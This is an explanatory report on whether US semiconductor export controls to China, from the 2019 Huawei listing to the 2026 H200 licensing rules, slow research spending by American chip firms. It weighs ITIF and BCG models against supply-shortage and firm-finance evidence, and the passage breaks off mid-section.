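# Do technology export controls slow research and development in the country that imposes them?

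## What chip export controls restrict, and how an effect on research is measured

An export control forbids selling certain goods or technology abroad, or requires a licence to do so. The United States has tightened such controls on semiconductors since 2018, mostly to restrict sales to China. Successive administrations have wanted to slow China's progress in advanced chips, and in the artificial intelligence (AI) that runs on them, while keeping the American industry ahead. These aims can conflict, because chip firms fund research largely from sales and China is the world's largest chip market.

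Qualcomm, a Californian designer of phone chips, used to supply Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a list of buyers that need special permission to receive American technology. Huawei later developed its own advanced chip with SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. *Collateral Damage*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, forecast that Qualcomm could lose more than $10 billion in revenue in 2024. If that forecast was right, and if a firm in Qualcomm's position spends a fifth of its sales on research (a round number for illustration), the lost sales would have paid for $2 billion of research a year. The firm could still protect its research by finding other customers or accepting lower profits. The main dispute is whether firms actually do so.

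In this report, the home country is the one that imposes the control, and home firms are firms based there that lose the right to sell. The targeted country and targeted firms are those to which the home government intends to deny the technology.

### Buyers, chips and machines

The oldest of the US controls is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations whose activities the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) judges contrary to US national security or foreign policy. BIS is the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces the export rules. Sellers need a licence to supply controlled goods to a listed organisation, but BIS can grant one, so a listing is less than an embargo. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between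 November 2020 and April 2021. Its guidance for Huawei restricted 5G technology but not 4G.

The list also covers only the firms it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium tied to the Chinese government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not list Honor, and by mid-2021 Honor was selling phones with Qualcomm chips, so Qualcomm regained part of the Huawei business it had lost. In September 2025 BIS tried to narrow this gap with a rule extending the controls to affiliates of listed firms, but it suspended the rule two months later. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs that suspension to 10 January 2027.

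Other controls depend on the product and apply to every buyer in a country. BIS sets a performance threshold, and exporters need a licence to send a chip above it to China. Since October 2023 the threshold has been based on two measures. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can carry out per second, weighted by the length of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area, and it is included so that the rule also covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could install in greater numbers. The threshold mainly affects AI chips, which are processors for training or running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-centre products.

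The remaining controls cover the machines that make chips. A factory without them cannot produce advanced chips, however good the designs. The rules of October 2022 restricted equipment for making chips "smaller than 14 nanometers", a label for a generation of manufacturing technology. These controls affect equipment makers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and the Dutch firm ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuit patterns onto silicon.

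These controls would achieve little if foreign firms could take over the orders, and the main US tool for preventing that is the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, an item made abroad with American technology, software or equipment can fall under US controls even if it never enters the United States. BIS applied the rule to Huawei in 2020, after which a Taiwanese foundry using American machines could need a US licence before making chips for Huawei. BIS extended the rule to advanced computing in October 2022 and to further chips and chipmaking equipment in December 2024, with exemptions for countries whose own policies match those of the United States. The Netherlands and Japan had by then introduced their own equipment controls. The rule also matters for American firms, because it makes it harder for a Korean or Taiwanese competitor to pick up a sale that an American firm has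 to refuse. It does not stop a Chinese competitor that can manage without American technology.

### The rules from May 2019 to December 2026

BIS followed the Huawei listing of May 2019 with a similar listing of SMIC in December 2020. The largest change came in October 2022, when BIS restricted advanced chips and chipmaking machines for China as a whole. The new rules covered Nvidia's two leading AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, and cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second to bring them below the threshold. In October 2023 BIS changed the threshold to cover those chips too, and Nvidia designed another, the H20, to fall below the new one.

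In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 as well, which left the company with unsold stock made for the Chinese market. By August the government had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds. Chinese regulators then raised security concerns about the chip.

In December 2025 President Trump made a larger concession, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. Under a January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but few chips were shipped at first. AsiaOne's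 *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal". China also required import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries in August and noted that most of each company's US allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

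Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

As of early December 2026, the United States still bars its most advanced AI chips from China and reviews H200 sales case by case, though Nvidia is not selling any there. The controls on listed buyers and on chipmaking machines remain. The newest controls cover computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips bound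 for any overseas data centre they know will supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for American companies operating there. The same rule formally ends the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that BIS never enforced. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. Congress is considering several stricter bills, including the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment.

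### Sales, research spending, research intensity and research results

People who say controls "hurt innovation" may have any of four quantities in mind, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Export controls act directly on sales, but sales figures are hard to interpret because Chinese firms can use chips located outside China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides Chinese customers with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The supplier may record a chip that ends up in such a data centre as a sale outside China. To that extent, a fall in recorded Chinese sales overstates what the home firm has lost.

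Research spending is the amount a firm reports as research and development expense. It includes some work that firms do only because of the controls. When Nvidia's engineers turned the H100 into a slower chip for China, their salaries would normally have counted as research spending, even though the result was a worse product.

Research intensity is research spending divided by sales, and it is the most misleading of the four measures when quoted alone. Suppose a firm has sales of $1,000 million and spends $200 million on research, an intensity of 20 per cent, and an export control then removes $100 million of its sales. If the firm cuts research in proportion, to $180 million, intensity stays at 20 per cent even though research spending has fallen by $20 million. If it keeps spending $200 million, intensity rises to 22 per cent even though research spending has not changed.

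Research results, such as patents, new products and faster chips, arrive years after the spending, so a cut in research spending in 2023 might not affect the products of 2024. Results are also hard to measure, because two patents can differ enormously in value, and a firm short of money may drop its most speculative projects first, which would barely change its patent total for some time.

### The counterfactual

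A control has slowed research at home if research is lower than it would have been without the control. What would have happened without it is the counterfactual, and the comparison with last year's figure is no substitute. Suppose that a firm's research spending would have grown by 10 per cent a year, and that under the control it grows by 6 per cent:

| Year | Spending with the control | Spending without it | Shortfall |
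| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 106 | 110 | 4 |
| 2 | 112 | 121 | 9 |
| 3 | 119 | 133 | 14 |

The firm can truthfully report record research spending every year, but by the third year it is spending about a tenth less than it would have without the controls. Over the three years it forgoes 27 units of research spending, more than a quarter of its original annual budget. An outsider can see only what the firm actually spent and has to estimate what it would have spent otherwise.

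It is just as easy to overstate the harm from export controls by attributing to them losses that had other causes. In May 2023 China banned the memory chips of Micron, an American manufacturer, from certain infrastructure. CSIS treats the ban as retaliation for the US controls and suggests that it likely contributed to a 49 per cent fall in Micron's revenue in its 2023 fiscal year. But most of the fall would have happened anyway, because more than eight months of that fiscal year had passed before the ban and memory prices were in a worldwide slump.

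China's chip market would also have changed without US controls, which makes their effect harder to estimate. Beijing adopted a plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, well before the Huawei listing, and has favoured domestic suppliers as they became able to compete. Washington had approved sales of the H200 chip, yet in November 2026 about 600,000 of them sat in Hong Kong because Beijing withheld permission to import them in bulk, according to Reuters reporting carried by AsiaOne. Attributing every missing Chinese sale to US rules therefore gives too high an estimate. The size of the error is uncertain because the controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to want independence.

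### Comparing firms and reading share prices

Economists mostly estimate the missing column by one of two methods. In a difference-in-differences study they take the firms that a control affects and a group of similar firms that it does not, and compare how much each group changed over the same period:

- Firms that sold to targeted Chinese buyers: average sales go from 100 to 104, a change of +4.
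- Similar firms that did not: average sales go from 100 to 110, a change of +10. The estimated effect is 4 − 10 = −6.

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a recession or a boom in AI. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would have grown in parallel without the control. Nobody can check this directly, so researchers usually check whether the groups grew in parallel in the years before. The subtraction also misses any harm that both groups share. For example, if foreign buyers grow wary of American suppliers in general, the comparison firms lose business too. If the comparison firms instead win orders that the affected firms had to give up, the estimate of the harm is too large.

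Differences in firm size make the effect especially hard to measure in this industry. A few very large companies do most of the research, but an average across many firms may count a small component maker as heavily as Nvidia. There is also no similar, unaffected firm to compare Nvidia with.

The other method, the event study, uses share prices. Researchers estimate how a share would have moved given the movement of the whole market, and call the remainder the abnormal return:

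- A chip firm's shares fall 6 per cent in the days around the announcement of a control.
- The market falls 4 per cent, and this share normally moves in line with it. The abnormal return is −2 per cent.

The October 2022 rules show why it matters to correct for other market movements. An index of the 30 largest US-listed chip companies fell 8 per cent after the announcement, but that fall includes the effect of everything else that moved markets that week, so it can't all be attributed to the rules. In an April 2024 study summarised by CSIS, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated the loss for affected US firms at 2.5 per cent, or $130 billion in total, though the two figures cover different sets of firms.

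An event study reflects only what investors did not already expect, so it understates the effect of a control that leaked beforehand. It also measures changes in expected profits, not in research. The $130 billion is the fall in the value of shareholders' stakes. If a firm responded to a control by cancelling long-term projects, its shareholders might even be pleased for a while, and its share price would then hold up because it was doing less research.

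## The case that lost sales cut research at home

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, opposed the Huawei listing from the start. Huawei spent $70 billion on components in 2018, of which about $11 billion went to American firms. ITIF (2019) warned that cutting them off would hurt US competitiveness and speed up China's technological independence. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade body, is milder and accepts export controls that are "carefully calibrated and targeted" in its *2025 Factbook* (2025). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has called the policy a failure.

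The common economic argument is that chip firms have to spend heavily before they sell anything, so a smaller market makes research less worthwhile and leaves less money to pay for it. Meanwhile, Chinese customers buy their chips from a competitor, which helps pay for that competitor's research.

### Fixed costs and the size of the market

Designing a chip costs about the same whether the firm sells a hundred thousand or ten million, and that cost has risen steeply. ITIF's *Export Controls Shrink the Global Markets U.S. Semiconductors Need to Survive* cites estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that a 5-nanometre chip costs $540 million to design, against $175 million for an older 10-nanometre one. A factory module for the newer generation costs $5.4 billion to build, against $1.7 billion for the older one. Each generation therefore needs more sales than the last to break even.

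ITIF illustrates this with an imaginary firm. It spends $400,000 on research, design and machinery before making its first unit. Each unit then costs $10,000 to make and sells for $14,500. (ITIF prints a price of $14,450, but its results fit the higher figure.)

- If the firm sells 100 units, it takes in $1,450,000 and spends $1,400,000, for a profit of $50,000.
- If export controls limit it to 75 units, it takes in $1,087,500 and spends $1,150,000, for a loss of $62,500.

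Losing a quarter of its sales costs the firm $362,500 in revenue but saves it only $250,000 in production costs. If it must also put 20 per cent of revenue into its next product, it has to sell 250 units to break even.

A smaller market can reduce research by lowering its expected return or by leaving firms less cash to fund it. Before starting a design, a firm estimates what the chip will earn over its lifetime, and without sales to China some designs no longer repay their cost. This is true for rich and poor firms alike. Cash matters because chip firms pay for most research out of current sales. Lenders are wary of financing it, since a failed design leaves them nothing to seize. A firm with billions in the bank can keep funding research when cash from sales falls, but a small designer may have to drop a project it still expects to be profitable. ITIF's hypothetical firm is close to breaking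 even, so the example overstates the cash problem for a very profitable company.

Even so, a lost sale takes away much more cash than the part that would have gone to research. *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors* (Varas and Varadarajan, 2020), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study that the Semiconductor Industry Association commissioned, puts the gross margin of American chip firms at 62 per cent in 2018. This means that 62 cents of each dollar of sales remained after the cost of making the chips. About 17 cents of that went to research, and the rest covered other overheads and profit. A firm that loses a dollar of sales and wants to leave its research untouched has to find the whole 62 cents elsewhere.

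### Evidence from medicines and French exporters

Economists have tested the link between market size and innovation in the drug industry, which also spends heavily before its first sale. Good products enlarge their own markets, so if larger markets see more inventions, either could be causing the other. To avoid this problem, Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used changes in market size that were unrelated to pharmaceutical research. As the American baby-boom generation aged, the market for drugs used by young people shrank and the market for drugs used by the middle-aged grew. A 1 per cent increase in the potential market for a category of drug led to 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs in that category, counting generic copies.

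That is a very large response, and later work found a much smaller one. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon, Scott-Morton and colleagues, 2015) estimated that a 1 per cent larger expected market raises the number of new drug substances by about 0.23 per cent. On that estimate, a market a quarter smaller would lead to roughly 6 per cent fewer new drug substances.

*The Heterogeneous Impact of Market Size on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud, Lequien and colleagues, 2024) followed French manufacturers whose existing export markets grew or shrank for reasons outside the firms' control. When foreign demand rose, sales and jobs increased at once, but only the firms that were already the most productive patented more, two to five years later. The researchers argue that this is because a bigger market also attracts more competitors, which discourages weaker firms from innovating.

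The French result helps ITIF's case in two ways. American chip designers are among the most productive firms in the world, the kind whose research responds to foreign demand. The delay also means that a control imposed in October 2022 might have had little visible effect on patents before 2025. The studies agree on the direction of the effect, but the drug estimates differ about twentyfold. Neither industry had a government close one large market while demand boomed in the others.

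### A competitor financed by the lost customers

When American firms cannot sell to a Chinese buyer, the buyer may turn to a Chinese supplier it would otherwise have rejected. A Chinese chipmaker with the same costs as ITIF's imaginary firm would move from a loss to a profit if its sales rose from 75 units to 100, and it could spend the profit on research. It also learns from demanding customers, who now have a reason to help it fix the faults in its chips. Eventually it may take business from American firms in countries that the controls do not cover.

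ITIF's main example is Huawei. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) estimates that American firms lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024, while Huawei increased its research spending by a larger percentage than Alphabet, Apple or Microsoft did. After losing access to Google's Android services, Huawei launched its own operating system, HarmonyOS, which now runs on more than a billion devices. In 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman publicly thanked the United States for its sanctions, according to ITIF's *Huawei Chairman Thanks US Sanctions for Fueling China's Chip Breakthroughs* (2026). This is weak evidence, because Huawei has an obvious interest in persuading Washington that the sanctions failed. Huawei's recovery abroad is also incomplete. It shipped 20 per cent of the world's smartphones in 2019 and 4 per cent in late 2024.

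Huang makes a similar argument about AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China* reports an interview in which he said that the policy "has already largely backfired", though he allowed that it might have made sense at the time. He thinks giving up a market as large as China speeds up the country's drive for self-sufficiency, while keeping American firms there would spread American technology. He also argues that China can compete in AI anyway because it has cheap energy and many excellent researchers.

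Software makes this argument stronger for Nvidia than for most chip firms. Tech Policy Press points out that Chinese developers used to write their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. A developer who moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite that work, and then has less reason to come back. Each developer who moves makes the rival platform more useful to the next, so a sale lost in 2023 can lead to more lost sales years after the control ends. Huang, however, is arguing for the right to sell his company's products, and his figure of zero covers only Nvidia's direct sales to Chinese customers.

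Varas and Varadarajan base the last step, in which the Chinese competitor goes abroad, on evidence from other industries. They divided Chinese firms' share of world supply by China's share of world demand, so a ratio above 1 means the firms had expanded beyond their home market. By 2018 the ratio was 1.6 in solar panels, 2.4 in telecoms networks and 1.4 in smartphones. As Chinese competitors grew, the operating margin of the leading non-Chinese firm fell by 83 per cent in solar panels, 91 per cent in telecoms and 51 per cent in smartphones. If chips followed the same pattern, Chinese firms would take 35 to 55 per cent of the world market, and American firms could no longer afford their present level of research.

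These precedents show that a large home market can support a strong exporter, but not that export controls create one, because Chinese firms in all three industries could still buy foreign technology as they rose. Varas and Varadarajan acknowledge this and expect chips to be much harder, noting that South Korea and Taiwan took 15 to 20 years to become leaders in their parts of the industry. The controls give a Chinese chipmaker more customers but deprive it of the best machines, so ITIF's argument holds only if the added customers help the chipmaker more than the loss of the machines hurts it.

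### ITIF's model of full decoupling

Long (2025), in *Decoupling Risks*, put numbers on the first part of the case for ITIF. The main scenario is full decoupling, in which American firms lose all their sales in China at once. The calculation starts from the industry's figures for 2024:

1. The world bought $630.5 billion of chips, and China accounted for 24 per cent of that, or $151.3 billion.
2. American firms supplied 50.7 per cent of the Chinese market, or $76.7 billion. Full decoupling removes all of it.
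3. American firms spent 17.7 per cent of their sales on research. Applied to $76.7 billion, that gives $13.6 billion of lost research.
4. The industry's total research spending, on the same basis, was $56.2 billion, so the cut is 24 per cent.

The milder scenarios use the same method. In the one called "Entity List", American firms lose a tenth of their Chinese sales.

| Scenario | Chinese sales lost | Research lost | Research remaining | Cut in research |
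| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full decoupling | $76.7 billion | $13.6 billion | $42.7 billion | 24% |
| 50 per cent | $38.4 billion | $6.8 billion | $49.5 billion | 12% |
| 25 per cent | $19.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $52.9 billion | 6% |
| Entity List | $7.7 billion | $1.4 billion | $54.9 billion | 2.4% |

The percentages in the last column only restate the percentage fall in sales, because Long assumes that firms keep spending the same share of sales on research. Under full decoupling, American firms would lose $76.7 billion of their $318 billion in worldwide chip sales, or 24 per cent. Research would therefore also fall by 24 per cent, whether firms spent 5 per cent of their sales on it or 50 per cent. The Semiconductor Industry Association gives a higher total for American research in 2024, $70.0 billion, or 22 per cent of sales. Using that total would raise the research loss under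 full decoupling to about $17 billion but leave the percentage unchanged.

The model's result therefore depends on whether research spending moves in step with sales. Long calls this assumption conservative, arguing that firms usually cut research by more than their sales fall. But the Semiconductor Industry Association, the source of much of the model's data, says that when chip sales collapsed in 2001 and 2002, research rose as a share of sales because firms kept spending. Research has also lagged behind rising sales. According to LaRocca (2026), *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition*, an article by the association's research director, American chip sales grew by 34 per cent in 2025, to $425 billion. Research grew by only 10 per cent, to $76.8 billion. If it had kept pace with sales, it would have passed $93 billion.

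However, firms may treat a slump or a boom as temporary, and permanently losing a large market could lead to deeper cuts. Based on the record, a 24 per cent fall is possible, but a smaller one is more likely, at least in the first few years.

Long also assumes that chips American firms cannot sell in China go unsold. If other customers buy them, the loss shrinks or disappears. In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS, Macchiavelli argues that American suppliers cannot easily find such customers, though this depends on the product and on demand elsewhere.

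The figure for lost sales may be too high for another reason. The industry's statistics count a chip as sold in China if an equipment maker there buys it, even if it ends up in an iPhone sold in Europe. Varas and Varadarajan estimate that Chinese device makers' demand for chips was $109 billion in 2018, compared with about $160 billion of chips shipped to the country. If the same proportion held in 2024, a ban on sales to Chinese companies would have cost American firms about $52 billion instead of $77 billion, and by Long's method, research would have fallen by about 16 per cent.

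The scenarios are also a poor guide to the cost of the present rules. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* describes full decoupling as hypothetical and the actual controls as limited. Its baseline year is 2024, when the Huawei listing and the AI chip rules were already in force, so the model estimates the cost of further lost sales and leaves out those American firms had already lost. ITIF's estimate of $33 billion in lost sales to Huawei over four years comes to about $8 billion a year. At 17.7 per cent of sales, that would have paid for roughly $1.5 billion of research a year, or less than 3 per cent of the industry's total. The AI chip rules add to this loss, mostly at Nvidia.

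The model gives little support to the idea that lost sales would finance a Chinese competitor. Long divides the $76.7 billion among other countries by their current shares of each type of chip. South Korean firms gain $20.6 billion, mostly in memory, and firms in mainland China gain only $9.1 billion. Ten years after full decoupling, Chinese firms have 7.3 per cent of the world market, compared with about 6 per cent without it. However, Long assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop Korean and Taiwanese firms from taking the orders. In practice it does, so Chinese suppliers could gain a larger share of advanced chip sales.

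In Long's calculations, the shortfall in research shrinks from 24 per cent in the first year to 21 per cent after five years and about 17 per cent after ten, because she expects American sales in China to grow more slowly than sales elsewhere. ITIF warns of a lasting loss of leadership as American firms fall behind and their rivals reinvest, but its model does not include that process.

### Boston Consulting Group's forecast of 2020

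Varas and Varadarajan did try to include it. In March 2020 they forecast what would happen over the next three to five years both if the restrictions then in force continued and if the United States banned all chip sales to Chinese companies. The last column below gives LaRocca's report of the 2025 outcome.

| American chip firms | 2018 | Forecast: restrictions continue | Forecast: complete ban | Actual, 2025 |
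| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of world sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 53.4% |
| Sales | $226 billion | $190 billion | $143 billion | $425 billion |
| Research spending | $40 billion | $30–35 billion | $16–28 billion | $76.8 billion |

The forecast was more detailed than ITIF's model. Varas and Varadarajan examined whether Chinese buyers could find another supplier for each of 32 types of chip. They found alternatives, usually outside China, for about 73 per cent of Chinese demand. They also expected companies that were not on the Entity List to drop American suppliers in case they were listed next. They thought American firms could lose more than half of their business with Chinese customers even without new restrictions.

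Their range for research spending depends on how managers would respond. Under the existing restrictions, research spending would fall by 13 per cent if firms kept it at the same proportion of revenue, and by 25 per cent if they cut further to protect shareholders' returns. Under a complete ban, it would fall by 30 or 60 per cent. Weaker research would then lead to weaker products and more lost customers. This effect accounted for $25 billion of the $83 billion in sales that firms were expected to lose under a complete ban.

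The rules that followed were stricter than those of early 2020 but far short of a complete ban, so the forecast implied an American share of 30 to 40 per cent. By 2025 the actual share was the highest since 1984, and research spending had almost doubled.

The dollar figures are not a fair test, because Varas and Varadarajan applied their percentages to the market of 2018. World chip sales have since grown from about $475 billion to $795.6 billion, largely because of AI. Market share is a better test, but the AI boom affected that too, by increasing demand for the kind of chip in which American firms lead. Their share might have been even higher if they had been free to sell to China, so the 2025 figures cannot show that the controls did no harm. But a self-reinforcing decline should have reduced research budgets by then, and they had not fallen.

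The closest precedent for such a decline is in telecoms equipment. In 2000 Lucent, Nortel and Motorola led the world, with about $100 billion in combined revenue. The dot-com crash cut that revenue by 45 per cent in five years. According to Varas and Varadarajan, the three firms kept spending 12 per cent of revenue on research, so their research budget fell from $12 billion to $6.7 billion just as mobile networks were moving to new standards. European competitors eventually bought all three, and cheaper Chinese suppliers took a growing share of the market. Research fell in proportion to sales, as ITIF assumes, but it did so because demand collapsed across the whole industry. American chip firms, by contrast, lost Chinese customers during a boom. If spending on AI data centres fell sharply, they would have to maintain their research without much of the Chinese business that might have offset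 some of the loss.

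## The case that research at home does not depend on the lost sales

Many supporters of chip controls deny that American research needs Chinese customers. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites Nvidia's valuation of about $4 trillion as a sign that the controls are "not hobbling U.S. suppliers". In his June 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, David Feith, a former National Security Council official, argued that market share in China is the wrong measure of success and that controls let American companies "thrive at home and with trusted partners abroad".

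Other officials think the sales matter. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, accepted that selling the H20 would bring in money for the next generation of technology, according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). He still opposed the sales because he put keeping the chips from China's military first. Kessler, whose office enforces the controls, said in a Bureau of Industry and Security statement that supervised H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

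Nvidia's valuation reflects everything investors expect from AI, so it doesn't show what the company would be worth without the controls. Better arguments that research doesn't depend on the lost sales are based on how chip firms sell their products and set their research budgets.

### When supply is short

If a firm can sell every chip it makes, losing one group of customers may not reduce its sales. Suppose a firm can make 100 chips and has 130 orders, 30 of them from China. A ban on sales to China leaves 100 orders, so the firm still sells 100 chips. But if demand falls to 90 orders, again including 30 from China, the ban reduces its sales from 90 chips to 60.

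| Total orders | Orders from outside China | Chips sold without a ban | Chips sold with a ban | Sales lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 130 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 115 | 85 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 | 30 |

In the middle row, the firm has 115 orders, more than it can fill, but the ban still reduces its sales by 15. A shortage therefore prevents lost sales only if customers outside China would buy the firm's whole output.

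Even then, the seller may lose some revenue, because 130 buyers competing for 100 chips will pay more than 100 buyers will. The replacement buyers must also want the same product. When the US government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia could not simply sell its stock to American customers, who had better chips to choose from.

In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100 and H200. Their paper for the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours chip controls, points out that weaker chips for China use the same scarce inputs as the best ones. These include advanced manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, and the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The think tank's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips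 to China?* (2025) extends the point to the H200, which TSMC makes with the same generation of manufacturing technology as Blackwell.

Adamson and colleagues are mainly concerned with who gets the computing power. This also matters for research at home, because American AI companies need chips to do their own research. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its computing power for research, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). If a ban sends chips to American laboratories instead of Chinese buyers, it could increase research at home even if Nvidia's own research budget stays the same.

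But the same paper also includes scenarios in which supply can grow. In the most cautious of these, China buys chips equal to 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output, and American and allied customers still get everything they would have bought. Under a ban, Nvidia would then lose all of that additional business. The industry moves closer to this case over time, because a shortage encourages manufacturers to expand. Chinese orders that only lengthen waiting times this year could help to justify a new production line that opens in three years.

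Nvidia's statements are consistent with a loss that starts small and grows. Before the rules of October 2023, Kress, then the chief financial officer, told investors that worldwide demand was strong enough to prevent any "immediate material impact" from further restrictions (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia*). The company also warned of a permanent loss of opportunity in the long run (Butts, *Nvidia sees 'permanent loss' of business opportunity*). Once the rules came out, Kress said that the next quarter's sales forecast would have been higher without them (Fortune, 2023). So even during a severe shortage of AI chips, other buyers did not immediately make up for all the lost business.

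Supply was still tight in 2025. When Washington allowed H20 sales again that July, Nvidia could not quickly restart production because TSMC had no spare capacity, according to reporting cited by S&P Global. In December 2026, ABC News reported that chip manufacturers, packagers and memory makers were still struggling to keep up with AI demand.

The US government has written the argument into its licensing rules. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to sell the H200 to China must certify that the sale will not delay any American order and that production for China will not divert foundry capacity from chips of the same or a more advanced generation for American users. Shipments to China cannot exceed half of the company's American shipments of that product.

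These conditions protect American buyers, but they also limit the supply argument. If the certification is true, a Chinese sale adds to the company's total sales, and refusing it would lose that revenue outright. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 should therefore count as revenue it would have lost under a complete ban, unless the company misjudged its supply.

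A version of this argument also applies to equipment makers. If controls stop a chip factory from opening in China, a manufacturer may build one elsewhere and buy similar machines for it. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* concludes that the controls moved some demand for equipment out of China but probably did not change the overall path of demand. But an American firm benefits only if it wins the new order, and a competitor may take the old one. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, warns that Dutch and Japanese rules are looser than American ones, which lets firms from those countries take market share from American firms.

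This argument depends on the AI boom more than the other arguments that research at home is safe, because in a slump no other customers are waiting to buy what the firm can no longer export. Even in a boom, it applies poorly to specialised firms. A company that designs radio chips for one phone maker cannot sell them to a data centre.

### Whether research follows a firm's own cash

A firm that does lose sales can still protect its research if it earns enough. Take two imaginary companies with sales of $100 million each and the 62 per cent gross margin that Varas and Varadarajan reported for American chip firms. Each then loses a tenth of its sales:

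| $ million | Large, profitable firm | Small firm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross profit before the loss | 62 | 62 |
| Research spending | 17 | 35 |
| Other overheads | 10 | 25 |
| Profit before the loss | 35 | 2 |
| Profit after the loss, with research unchanged | 28.8 | −4.2 |

The sales are equal only to simplify the comparison. The profitable firm can keep its research spending unchanged and accept a lower profit. The small one must find $4.2 million, and if it takes all of that from its research budget, its research spending falls by 12 per cent.

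In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) followed American high-tech companies from 1990 to 2004. Among firms that had been publicly traded for 15 years or less, research rose and fell with cash flow and with the money they raised by selling shares. Among older firms, they found no significant effect of either. The link among young firms was strong enough to explain most of the American research boom of the 1990s.

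Young firms can limit cuts to their research by saving cash. Brown and Petersen (2011) estimated in *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* that young firms used their cash reserves to reduce swings in research by about 75 per cent during the boom and bust of 1998 to 2002. At that rate, a shock that would otherwise have cut research by 20 per cent would have cut it by about 5 per cent. More established firms kept their research steady without drawing on reserves in this way.

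The companies that lose the most from chip controls are mostly old by this standard. Nvidia has been publicly traded since 1999, and Qualcomm, AMD, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA for longer. In recent years Nvidia has spent more on share buybacks than on research, so it could replace much of its lost Chinese income by returning less to shareholders. Companies like these are unlikely to cut research for lack of cash.

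These studies can't show that the lost sales have no effect, though. Cash flow and prospects tend to move together, because a firm whose products sell well has more money for research and a better reason to do it. An export control reduces both. The findings on older firms also come from ordinary fluctuations, not from the permanent loss of a large market.

To maintain research spending when sales fall, managers also have to accept lower profits. Varas and Varadarajan's more pessimistic forecasts assumed that managers would cut research to protect shareholders' returns, and a large buyback programme does not guarantee that they would protect research instead.

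A rich firm could keep up its research through the first years of a downturn, but its wealth protects it less as margins shrink. Small firms are exposed from the start, and borrowing may not help them. Schumacher notes in CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* that the New York Fed's study of American export controls since 1997 found that both bank lending and profitability fell. A small supplier could therefore lose its customer and part of its credit at the same time.

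### Competition at the frontier

Chip firms base their research budgets on competition as well as last year's sales. Nvidia designs a new AI chip because AMD is designing one and because Google and Amazon make their own. If Nvidia skipped a generation of chips to save money, it would risk losing customers in every market.

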